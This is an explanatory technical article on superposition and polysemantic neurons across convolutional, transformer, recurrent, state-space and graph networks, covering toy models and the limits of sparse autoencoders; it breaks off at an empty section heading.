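# Superposition across neural network architectures: convolutional networks, vision transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models

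## Features, neurons and the four kinds of network

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, contains a unit labeled 4e:55 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined this unit with feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a chosen unit responds strongly. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than anything the three have in common.

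One proposed explanation for units like this is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trace the idea in artificial networks to work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. That work suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a mixture of the embeddings its separate meanings would have. Meanwhile, researchers studying single units that respond to unrelated things suspected that the combined activity of other units distinguishes the meanings, and this idea grew into the superposition hypothesis. Most later research on the hypothesis concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

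### Features and directions

A layer of a neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activation vectors. The length of each vector is the layer's number of dimensions. Depending on the architecture, the layer produces one vector for each position in an image, each patch of an image, or each token of a text (a word or part of a word).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle, a floppy ear, or the fact that a sentence is in French. This definition is loose, and researchers have not made it much more precise. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, though they said they were not very attached to it. It defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

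In the standard account each feature corresponds to one direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer could produce. Write fᵢ for the value of feature *i* on some input (zero if the property is absent) and wᵢ for its direction. The activation vector is then a weighted sum:

v = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis requires only that, once the network has computed whether a photograph contains a floppy ear, it adds the answer to the vector along a fixed direction. This last step is linear, although the answer itself is a very complicated function of the pixels. The hypothesis is an assumption about trained networks and doesn't follow from how they are built.

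### What counts as a neuron

Elhage and colleagues call only some entries of an activation vector neurons, a distinction that matters a lot when comparing architectures. Suppose a layer passes its vector straight to another layer that only multiplies it by a matrix. They don't call the entries of this vector neurons, because someone could rotate all the vectors and build the opposite rotation into the next matrix without changing what the network computes. Every entry would then mean something different, so there is no reason to expect any given entry to mean anything in particular.

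An elementwise nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each entry separately, removes this freedom. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation therefore changes the result, which makes the axes corresponding to individual entries special. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and its axes neurons. A feature may or may not line up with one of these axes. Without a nonlinearity, or something else that treats the entries separately, it hardly makes sense to ask what a single entry responds to.

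A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as 4e:55 does, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Polysemantic neurons make it harder to read an algorithm off a network's weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

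### Superposition and interference

A layer with *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others. The simplest way to read feature *i* is to take the inner product of the activation vector with the direction wᵢ, which measures how far the vector points that way. If all the directions have length one, the result is

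wᵢ · v = fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature *j*, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the desired value, and the sum is interference. For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If the first feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, reading the second feature gives −½ instead of the correct 0. The sum includes only features that are active on a given input, so interference stays small when few features are active at once.

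Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions from which each feature can still be read back. The definition requires features to be readable because any number of directions fit in a plane, whether or not they store any information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines both overlap and recovery precisely. Every feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, and a single decoder (any function that takes the activation vector and returns estimates of the features) must recover each feature to within a stated tolerance, measured by the share of the feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. A set with fewer features than dimensions can meet both conditions, so Shi and colleagues separately count the recoverable features per dimension, and a count above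 one is superposition in the usual sense.

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, though people often treat them as the same. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along the two axes of a plane, one per neuron, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are still only two features in two dimensions. Polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, whereas no rotation changes how much feature directions overlap. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. A word embedding, for example, can hold features in superposition although, strictly speaking, it has no neurons.

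The older phrase "distributed representation" can cause similar confusion. In neuroscience and machine learning, it sometimes means only that many neurons help represent each thing. A network can do this without superposition by representing features along perpendicular directions that are rotated relative to the neurons. Olah and colleagues first used "superposition" in a slightly different sense, for a circuit that takes a feature with its own neuron and spreads it in the next layer over neurons that mainly have other functions.

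### Where each architecture keeps its activations

**Convolutional networks.** A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 keeps its activations on a grid laid over the image. Each position on the grid has a vector, whose entries are called channels. To compute one channel of the next layer, the network takes a small window of positions, multiplies the values in it by a set of weights and adds up the results. It uses the same weights at every position, so a channel that detects a curve in the top left corner detects the same curve everywhere else. Researchers therefore count a channel as one neuron, however many positions it covers. By that count, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the early work on the subject. Two such neurons are connected by a small grid of weights, for instance five by five, so a car detector can depend on windows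 above and wheels below.

InceptionV1 applies ReLU elementwise after each convolution and passes the result to the next layer, so it makes sense to ask what a single channel responds to. Each vector's position on the grid already shows where in the image something is, so the vector does not need to encode that location.

**Vision transformers.** A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and gives each patch a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention lets a patch take in information from other patches, and a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each patch alone. Each part reads the patch's vector and adds its result to it. The running total, carried from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream.

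In a vision transformer, the entries of the MLP's wide hidden layer are neurons in the full sense, because each passes through GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The residual stream passes through no elementwise nonlinearity. The network rescales the stream before each part uses it, but nothing in the design makes a single entry more meaningful than a weighted combination of entries. Superposition can therefore occur in both the hidden layer and the residual stream, while polysemanticity, as a property of neurons, applies only to the hidden layer. Language transformers have the same layout, with tokens in place of patches.

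**Recurrent networks.** A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a single vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the basic version the new state is

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input at step *t*, W and U are matrices, b is a constant vector and σ is an elementwise nonlinearity, usually tanh or ReLU. The whole state goes through σ at each step, so its entries are neurons. Theorists also study a linear version without σ, because they can solve it exactly, and in that version the state can be rotated freely and has no neurons.

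Unlike an image network, a recurrent network must keep whatever it will need later from its earlier inputs in a single fixed-size vector. When it processes a sentence, information about the first word has to fit in the same vector as information about everything it has read since. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and can use earlier ones through attention.

**State-space models.** A state-space model is a sequence model that updates its memory, called the state, by a linear recurrence. Older versions use the same two matrices at every step, multiplying the old state by one and adding the new input multiplied by the other. Selective models, of which Mamba is the best known, make the update depend on the input, so they can keep some information and let the rest fade. Mamba also has a residual stream like a transformer's, with one vector per token that each layer updates,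 so features might be in superposition in the state, the residual stream or both.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, set out the steps of one Mamba layer:

1. The layer reads the token's residual-stream vector and makes two new vectors from it by matrix multiplication. One of them passes through SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU, and becomes a gate.
2. A short convolution mixes the other vector with those of the few tokens just before it. The result also passes through SiLU. Call it cₜ.
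3. The recurrent state becomes hₜ = a(cₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + b(cₜ), where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The factor a sets how much of the old state to keep and the term b is what the layer writes.
4. The layer reads the state out linearly, with weights that themselves depend on cₜ, and adds a direct contribution from cₜ.
5. It multiplies this readout by the gate, entry by entry, applies one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

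SiLU acts on the gate and on cₜ, but not on the residual stream or the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba has almost no counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, and they settled for SiLU's output entries when they needed something to compare with those neurons. The recurrent state is an intermediate case. No nonlinearity is applied to it, so its entries fall outside the usual definition of a neuron. But step 3 multiplies the state entry by entry, and each entry can decay at its own rate. An arbitrary rotation would break this entry-by-entry structure, so the entries are not interchangeable in the way that those of a residual stream are.

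### Two claims

The first claim, that superposition does not depend on architecture, is more often assumed than defended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes superposition as a property of neural networks in general. The reasoning behind the assumption goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who showed superposition in a toy ReLU network trained on artificial data. The conditions they identified (many features, each rarely active, and a nonlinearity to filter out interference) are not specific to one architecture. They thought it likely that superposition also occurs in real networks, but were much less sure that the exact geometry they had found does.

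A related but stronger claim is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality and presented it as a deliberately speculative hypothesis. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a few low-level detectors that recur in several convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues examined the hypothesis in transformers and Mamba, expecting their mechanisms to be somewhere between identical and wholly different. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim of this kind. It suggests that the choice between attention and a recurrent state may have a negligible effect on a language model's core semantic understanding.

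The claim that superposition occurs in every architecture is different from universality, because two networks could learn the same features and pack them quite differently. It also leaves open how much superposition each architecture has. Elhage and colleagues expected less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of their neurons on any given input and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Nagaraj and colleagues, although they emphasize similarity, propose that Mamba's fixed-size memory pushes unrelated formatting quirks into shared units, where a transformer would keep them separate. A stronger version of the claim is that architecture makes little difference to how much superposition there is or how it works.

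The second claim is that interpretability research, the effort to work out what goes on inside trained networks, should therefore put superposition first. Elhage and colleagues made the most developed case for its importance, on grounds of safety. They argued that a complete list of a model's features would greatly help in establishing confidence that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone, because only with such a list could someone say that no feature of a certain kind takes part in a certain computation. Superposition makes such a list hard to produce, and they called any method that produces one a "solution to superposition". Nagaraj and colleagues later called superposition a central obstacle to reverse-engineering networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls polysemanticity, which it links closely to superposition, "a primary bottleneck".

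An argument about transfer links the two claims joined by "therefore". If superposition works the same way everywhere, a method that untangles it in one network should be useful in others, including designs not yet invented. Olah and colleagues described similar stakes for universality. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models that matter particularly to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

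## Why a network packs more features than it has dimensions

Overlapping directions cause interference, so they must also have a benefit if a network uses them. Elhage and colleagues studied this tradeoff in a network small enough to inspect completely. They made up the features, so they knew what the network had to represent and could read each feature's direction from the trained weights.

### The toy model

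The network squeezes *n* feature values into a vector with *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover them:

1. Each feature value fᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The features are independent of one another.
2. The hidden vector is h = Wf, the same weighted sum of directions as before, with wᵢ as column *i* of the matrix W.
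3. The readout is f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with every feature's direction, and b adds a constant to each result before ReLU.
4. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ stands in for how much a real task depends on feature *i*. Training adjusts W and b to make the loss small.

Training can leave a feature out, give it a direction at right angles to all the others, or let its direction overlap with some of them. If the network leaves a feature out, the readout can do no better than output the feature's average value, which adds the feature's variance times its importance to the loss. Representing the feature removes that loss but adds interference to every reading along an overlapping direction.

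The number of features a network represents depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. Without sparsity, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the network represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five as the corners of a pentagon. In larger versions, as sparsity rises, the least important of the represented features start to overlap first, followed by the most important ones.

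### Why the linear version keeps only the most important features

Without the ReLU, the same network always learns the *m* most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. An active feature then interferes with the output for every feature it overlaps with, including inactive ones. Making the features rarer reduces this interference, but it also reduces the loss from leaving a feature out by the same proportion, so sparsity never makes overlap the better option.

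The survey by Shi and colleagues gives a bound for independent features of equal importance. If each of *n* features has variance σ², a network with *m* dimensions that stores *m* features perfectly and outputs the mean for the rest has a total error of (n − m)σ². No choice of directions and linear readout can do better. For five features in two dimensions, leaving out three gives a total error of 3σ², whereas storing all five as a pentagon and reading each along its own direction gives 7.5σ².

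ReLU changes the result because it treats negative and positive interference differently. If only feature *i* is active, the reading of an inactive feature *j* before ReLU is (wᵢ · wⱼ)fᵢ plus the bias. If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, the inner product is negative and ReLU sets the reading to zero, the correct value. If the inner product is slightly positive, a negative bias can push the reading below zero, but it also lowers the readings of active features.

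This leaves mainly the inputs on which several features are active at once, and as features become rarer, these inputs become rarer even faster. With five features at 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs contain no active feature, 33% contain one and only 8% contain two or more. Halving the frequency of every feature quarters the chance that any given two are active together.

Some combinations of active features cannot be recovered from h. With three feature directions 120 degrees apart, ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three features are active with equal values, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none are active. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout can distinguish these two inputs.

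### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features, each either 0 or 1, and a single number to store them in:

h = f₁ − f₂

Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of each other. Exactly one is active on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of inputs, and both are active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The ReLU readouts are ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂. The best linear readouts are 0.05 + h/2 for f₁ and 0.05 − h/2 for f₂.

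| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU readouts of f₁ and f₂ | Linear readouts of f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| Only f₁ | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and −0.45 |
| Only f₂ | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 and 0.55 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 |

The ReLU readouts are wrong only when both features are active. Each then has a squared error of 1, so its average squared error is 0.0025. A feature's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the ReLU readout explains about 95% of the variance (1 − 0.0025/0.0475). The linear readout is off by 0.45 whenever exactly one feature is active, and its average squared error is 0.02375, half the variance. Shi and colleagues work through this example for any frequency and show that the share of variance explained by the ReLU readout approaches 100% as the features become rarer, while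 the linear readout's share stays at 50%.

The two linear errors add up to 0.0475, the same total as storing f₁ perfectly and guessing the average of f₂, so sharing the dimension gains nothing with a linear readout. With ReLU, the total error falls to 0.005.

Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear probe, a linear readout of a network's activations. Here a probe could explain at most half the variance of a feature that one ReLU recovers almost perfectly. A mediocre probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent the feature.

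### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature network many times, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. The network switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature (W = [1, 0]), sharing the dimension between both features (W = [1, −1]) and giving the dimension to the second feature alone (W = [0, 1]). They compared these results with the calculated loss of each arrangement. The switch happens where one arrangement's loss drops below another's, so a small change in the data can produce a different arrangement.

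They then trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure what fraction of a dimension each feature received, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has ½. As sparsity varied, the values clustered at particular fractions: ¾ for features arranged as a tetrahedron, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms (eight corners in three dimensions). Opposite pairs were the preferred arrangement over a wide range of sparsities.

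Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. They do so because, when the features are very sparse, the loss consists mostly of single-feature errors, and minimizing those errors means spreading points over a sphere. The shapes depend on the features being alike, however. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon rarer, the other four moved toward it. When they made it rarer still, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model with a quadratic loss forms one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small shapes. The conditions for superposition are therefore a better guide to other networks than its geometry.

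### What an architecture can change

Architecture can affect all three conditions for superposition: more useful features than dimensions, sparsity, and a nonlinear readout that removes most of the interference.

A designer chooses the width of each layer, but the data and the task largely determine which features are useful. The architecture determines what else each vector has to carry, such as the features from earlier steps in a recurrent state.

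**Sparsity.** How often a feature is active depends on how much of the input one vector covers. If each position in an image has an independent 1% chance of containing a feature, a vector that summarizes 100 positions contains it 63% of the time. Merging positions can therefore make sparse features dense. How sparse a feature must be for sharing dimensions to be worthwhile depends on the model. For the quadratic toy model that Scherlis and colleagues developed, Shi and colleagues report that features may share dimensions once their kurtosis, a measure of how much rare extreme values contribute to a variable's spread, exceeds 3. A yes-or-no feature passes that threshold if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs.

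The readout affects how much interference is filtered out. ReLU removes negative interference completely, and its smooth variants remove most of it when it is large, but tanh lets small negative values through almost unchanged. Mamba reads its recurrent state linearly, so any filtering has to happen in later steps. The readout also affects how wide a layer must be. According to Shi and colleagues, if at most *k* features are active at once, a single linear map that reads every such combination to within a fixed error needs a width that grows almost with the square of *k*. For a procedure that searches for the few active features behind each vector, the required width grows only in proportion to *k*. In both cases, the width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

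Graph neural networks are a direct example of design choices changing how much features overlap. Their input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node has a vector, which every layer updates using the neighbors' vectors. A final pooling step merges all the nodes' vectors into one for the whole graph. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) trained three common types. A GCN takes a normalized sum of the neighbors' vectors, a GIN adds them up and applies a small network, and a GAT combines them using attention.

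In one task, the networks received chains of 20 nodes, most of which had one of 16 types, and had to report which types occurred on two adjacent nodes. As Pertl and colleagues widened the last layer, the overlap between feature directions fell, rose near 16 dimensions (one per type), then fell again. They suggest that around this point the networks use extra width to form new features instead of spreading out the ones they have. In the widest networks, the directions for whole graphs overlapped about as little as possible. The directions for single nodes often overlapped at least as much as random directions would.

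In the other task, the networks had to detect combinations of cycles of three, four, five and six nodes. Each layer had 16 dimensions, more than enough for four cycle features. Yet in 88% of GCN runs with average pooling, at least two of the four node-level directions were almost parallel, with an absolute cosine above 0.9. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel, reduced that share to 79%. It also reduced the share from 64% to 63% in GATs and from 44% to 41% in GINs, but with 250 training runs per architecture, these two drops could be due to chance. In the pooled vectors, max pooling made near-parallel pairs rarer in GCNs but somewhat more common in GATs and GINs.

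Pertl and colleagues describe all of this as superposition, but four features in 16 dimensions don't meet the stricter definition. They attribute the overlap to how a graph network detects cycles. It uses walks that return to their starting node, and detectors for similar cycle lengths share many of those walks. The way an architecture computes features can therefore make them overlap even when it has plenty of dimensions.

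A layer may not use all its dimensions. In some runs, the final ReLU set certain channels to zero on every input, which left fewer working dimensions than features. Replacing it with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, made these dead channels much rarer. A comparison of architectures therefore needs to count the dimensions in use as well as the nominal width.

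### Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

Rotation can make neurons polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features turned by 45 degrees. This explanation is most plausible when there is little pressure for features to line up with neurons. Pertl and colleagues found that pooling can create this pressure, as can a layer's nonlinearity. The more their pooling favored large values, the more closely features lined up with single channels. If rotation is the whole explanation, each feature has its own axis in some set of perpendicular axes. A testable consequence is that a layer with *m* dimensions has at most *m* features.

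Two features can also end up on one neuron by chance during training. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, used a network much like the toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one whose random starting weights matched it best.

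Two features have the same best match with probability 1/m, where *m* is now the number of neurons. Half the time, their weights on this neuron have opposite signs. One feature then makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, the ReLU at the output separates them, and training has no reason to move either. If the signs agree, the features interfere and at least one of them leaves. With *n* features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

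n²/2 × 1/m × ½ = n²/4m

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed with the formula. The shared neurons hold f₁ − f₂, as in the two-feature example, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Finding two features in opposite directions is therefore not enough to establish superposition, which also requires counting the features.

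Widening a layer removes the need for superposition in the toy model once there are as many dimensions as features, but incidental polysemanticity persists until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. However, the training data in *Incidental polysemanticity* never contained two features at once, and a reader objected that the result probably depends heavily on this. The reply was that it probably does, but that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. It remains unclear how much polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

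In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the seemingly unrelated inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" would seem to respond to both rivers and money.

### Features that occur together

The toy model's features are independent, but real features often aren't. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this list and recover it. The words were the features, so the true features were still known, but they now occurred together as they do in ordinary writing.

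Interference then often helped. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, and the network gave them similar directions, so either word raised the reading of the other. The clearest case was "Beatles", which the network barely recovered when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the surrounding words provided enough evidence to explain more than half of its variance, and interference improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar passages lacked the word, ReLU and a negative bias usually suppressed the false signal.

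Correlation also weakens the case against linear readouts, because correlated features contain less independent information. If *m* numbers can describe every combination in which the features occur, a linear network can recover all the features from *m* dimensions. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In one of their networks, a linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the twelve month names, even though no two months had perpendicular directions. The months formed a circle, consistent with how often they appear together in text. In another network, with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a looser test for linear superposition (half the variance explained), while 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout.

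Training settings affect which form appears. Separating features with ReLU requires a direction of length about one for each feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly *n*. In the linear solution, they add up to only *m*. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favors the linear solution, as does a very narrow layer. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words with related meanings formed clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back with weight decay. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore arrange their features differently, and an apparent difference between architectures could be due to weight decay instead.

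### Whether superposition needs a ReLU

In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and still fitted many features into two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value of up to 1, and almost all examples also contained distractor features with values of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. When Roe and Goldstein activated each of the 100 features alone, 31 produced the largest output at their own position. They spent about 30 hours on the experiment and said they were not confident in the findings.

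Several readers replied that ignoring false readings makes the task far too easy. Roe and Goldstein acknowledged that selecting one output could be seen as a hidden nonlinearity. Their result doesn't change the argument about the original loss, but it shows that the nonlinearity doesn't have to act on each entry separately. Picking the largest output can also work, and many networks end with a step like this when they choose a class or a next word.

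The dispute is about which errors count. In a layer with *m* dimensions, two random unit vectors have a squared inner product of about 1/m on average. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, one active feature therefore shifts a typical reading of an inactive one by only about 0.03. A later neuron that needs just a few of these features could work without filtering out such errors. But the squared errors over all 10,000 readings add up to about 10, ten times the squared error from leaving out the active feature altogether. Training a linear network on a loss that includes every reading, as Elhage and colleagues do, therefore leads it to avoid superposition, even though each individual reading is fairly accurate.

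## Sparse autoencoders and the limits of what they show

The toy models come with a list of their features, but researchers have to estimate a trained network's features from its activation vectors. Most use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each activation vector v, an SAE goes through two steps:

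1. The encoder multiplies v by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU: z = ReLU(Av + a). The entries of z are the latents, and most of them should be zero on any given input.
2. The decoder gives each latent a direction and adds the directions up, weighted by the latents' values: v̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c. The set of directions is the dictionary.

Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and the constants to make this loss small:

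|v − v̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term measures the error in the SAE's reconstruction of the vector. The second term, the L1 penalty, pushes latents toward zero, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The decoder's sum has the same form as the sum of feature directions in the standard account, so researchers hope that each dᵢ matches the direction of a real feature and each zᵢ matches that feature's value.

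The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, so the SAE underestimates their values. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses a TopK SAE to study a transformer trained on brain recordings.

An SAE's expansion factor is its number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in its input. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used an expansion factor of 32 on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so their SAEs had 73,728 latents.

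The SAE processes one activation vector at a time, from a single token, image patch or grid position. It has no information about neighboring vectors beyond what the network has already put into this one. Models whose memory is a matrix need a modified SAE.

A trained SAE doesn't label the directions it finds. Researchers label a latent by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Because there can be tens of thousands of latents, they usually use a language model to do this. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated a latent most strongly and write a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

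### Why a large dictionary does not prove superposition

Experimenters choose the number of latents in an SAE before training, so an SAE with 73,728 latents on a layer with 2,304 dimensions does not by itself show that the layer holds tens of thousands of features. Shi and colleagues note that the release of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, included a warning that many of its latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

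Leaving out dead latents, which never activate, lowers the count but doesn't solve the problem. A dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 12 million live ones. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, in which larger dictionaries had more live latents. A count of the network's own features should not depend on the dictionary size that researchers choose.

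A small example shows how extra latents can arise. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features, each 0 or 1, along perpendicular directions. There is no superposition, and the possible vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An SAE with one latent per feature rebuilds all four, at an L1 cost of 2 when both features are present. Now add a third latent whose direction, also of length one, points along the diagonal. This latent can rebuild (1, 1) alone with a value of √2, which lowers the cost to about 1.41. The encoder can compute all three latents:

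z₁ = ReLU(v₁ − v₂), z₂ = ReLU(v₂ − v₁), z₃ = √2 ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1)

The SAE now has three latents with overlapping directions, even though the layer's two features don't overlap. A TopK SAE that can use only one latent at a time needs all three to rebuild every vector.

Trained SAEs show related effects. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one general latent. In feature absorption, a general latent stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific latent covers them. One test for absorption uses latents that should respond to every word with a given first letter. Shi and colleagues report that training small dictionaries nested inside larger ones lowered the absorption score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05. The amount of absorption therefore depends heavily on the SAE's design.

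Braun and colleagues found an ordinary SAE with 593 latents clustered around a single direction. A second SAE, trained to preserve the language model's output and later activations, had only two latents there. The direction accounted for much of the variation in the activations. But disrupting it after the first token barely changed the output, so hundreds of the ordinary SAE's latents represented something the model hardly used.

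The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, also affects the result. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite this among several results on seed sensitivity, and their own experiments suggest a reason. After 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved from their random start. If SAEs end up close to where they start, different seeds will produce different dictionaries. Latents that recur across seeds are better candidates for features, but recurrence isn't proof, because many SAEs could also find the diagonal latent in the example above, which lowers the loss whatever the seed.

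### Networks with random weights

If an SAE recovers what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random network: one with every weight randomized, one that kept only the trained token embeddings, and one with the weights Pythia had before training. As a control, they ran the trained models on noise, replacing a token's embedding with new random numbers each time the token appeared.

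The main SAEs used TopK with *k* = 32 and an expansion factor of 64. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. In the largest model tested, descriptions of latents from random networks worked about as well as those from the trained network, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

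One possible explanation is that the input is already in superposition. Even a random language model gives each token a fixed vector. There are far more tokens than dimensions, and most tokens are rare. Multiplication by a weight matrix M preserves this structure:

M(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁(Mw₁) + f₂(Mw₂) + …

The features are the same and only their directions have changed. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more. Either way, an SAE could detect real superposition that has nothing to do with training. This especially complicates comparisons between architectures, because two language models may have similar latents simply because they read the same text.

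The latents from random networks did differ from those of trained networks. They tended to respond to one token or a handful, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". In the trained networks, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, and some responded to many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured how closely each latent was tied to single tokens using the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is low if one token accounts for nearly all the activation. The measure needs a fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't transfer directly to image patches.

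They claim only that average interpretability scores can't show whether SAEs find anything beyond what is in a random network. When researchers know what a network should represent, the difference between trained and random networks can be large. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that reads chess moves, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. According to Shi and colleagues, the best SAEs scored 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs on a random transformer of the same design. Linear probes, trained with the right answers, scored 0.98, so the SAEs had missed some of the available information.

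### Dictionaries with random directions

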